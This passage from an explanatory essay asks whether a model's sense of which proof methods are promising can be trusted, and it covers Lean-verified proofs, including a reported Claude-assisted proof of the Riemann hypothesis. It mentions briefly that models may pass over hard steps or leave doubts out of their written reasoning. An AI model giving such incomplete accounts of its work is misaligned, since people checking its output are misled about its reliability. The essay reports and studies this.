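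The model's written reasoning can't settle the question, since the model may leave out the doubt or express one that had no effect. Comparing many solutions would help identify the problems on which the model goes wrong, and changing the prompt would show whether the instruction mattered. But researchers would need the model's hidden states to find out whether a quality signal was high when it wrote the citation, and they would need to change that signal, as in the experiments on steering confidence, to find out whether it caused the model to continue. Outside researchers can't do either with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

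Observers also cannot tell from finished proofs whether reinforcement learning created the habit of passing over hard steps. People do this in papers too, with phrases such as "by standard arguments", so a model could have learned it from pretraining alone.

### Proofs that a computer checks

People can still rely on a model's results when they can check them completely. Mathematicians have long worked this way with human intuition. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, recalls that Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years proving claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by intuition. The proofs let them rely on the claims even though neither could fully reconstruct how Ramanujan had found them.

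A recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No one could have judged a proof of that length by intuition, and the verdict did not depend on whatever sense of promise guided Claude's search or on how often that sense was wrong.

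On hard problems, the cue that is right 90% of the time approved 45 correct solutions and 95 wrong ones out of every 1,000. If a perfect checker then examines those 140, it keeps the 45 and rejects the 95, so the cue's errors no longer lead anyone to accept a wrong answer. Those errors still waste time on the 95 wrong solutions and lose the five correct ones that the cue missed, but the checker examines only 140 solutions instead of 1,000.

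The protection covers only the statement that the computer checked. Fermat's last theorem concerns whole numbers greater than zero, and Klowden and Tao point out that a system that allowed zero could produce a formally valid "disproof". People therefore still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the result was worth proving. Li, Zhou and colleagues quote an open letter from September 2026 in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

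A model's sense of which methods are promising can also lead it to abandon one that would have worked. Lean then has no proof to check, and the mistake may go unnoticed. When a model chooses a research question or recommends a medical treatment, there is usually no formal statement to prove, so people have to judge its work by slower and less certain means.
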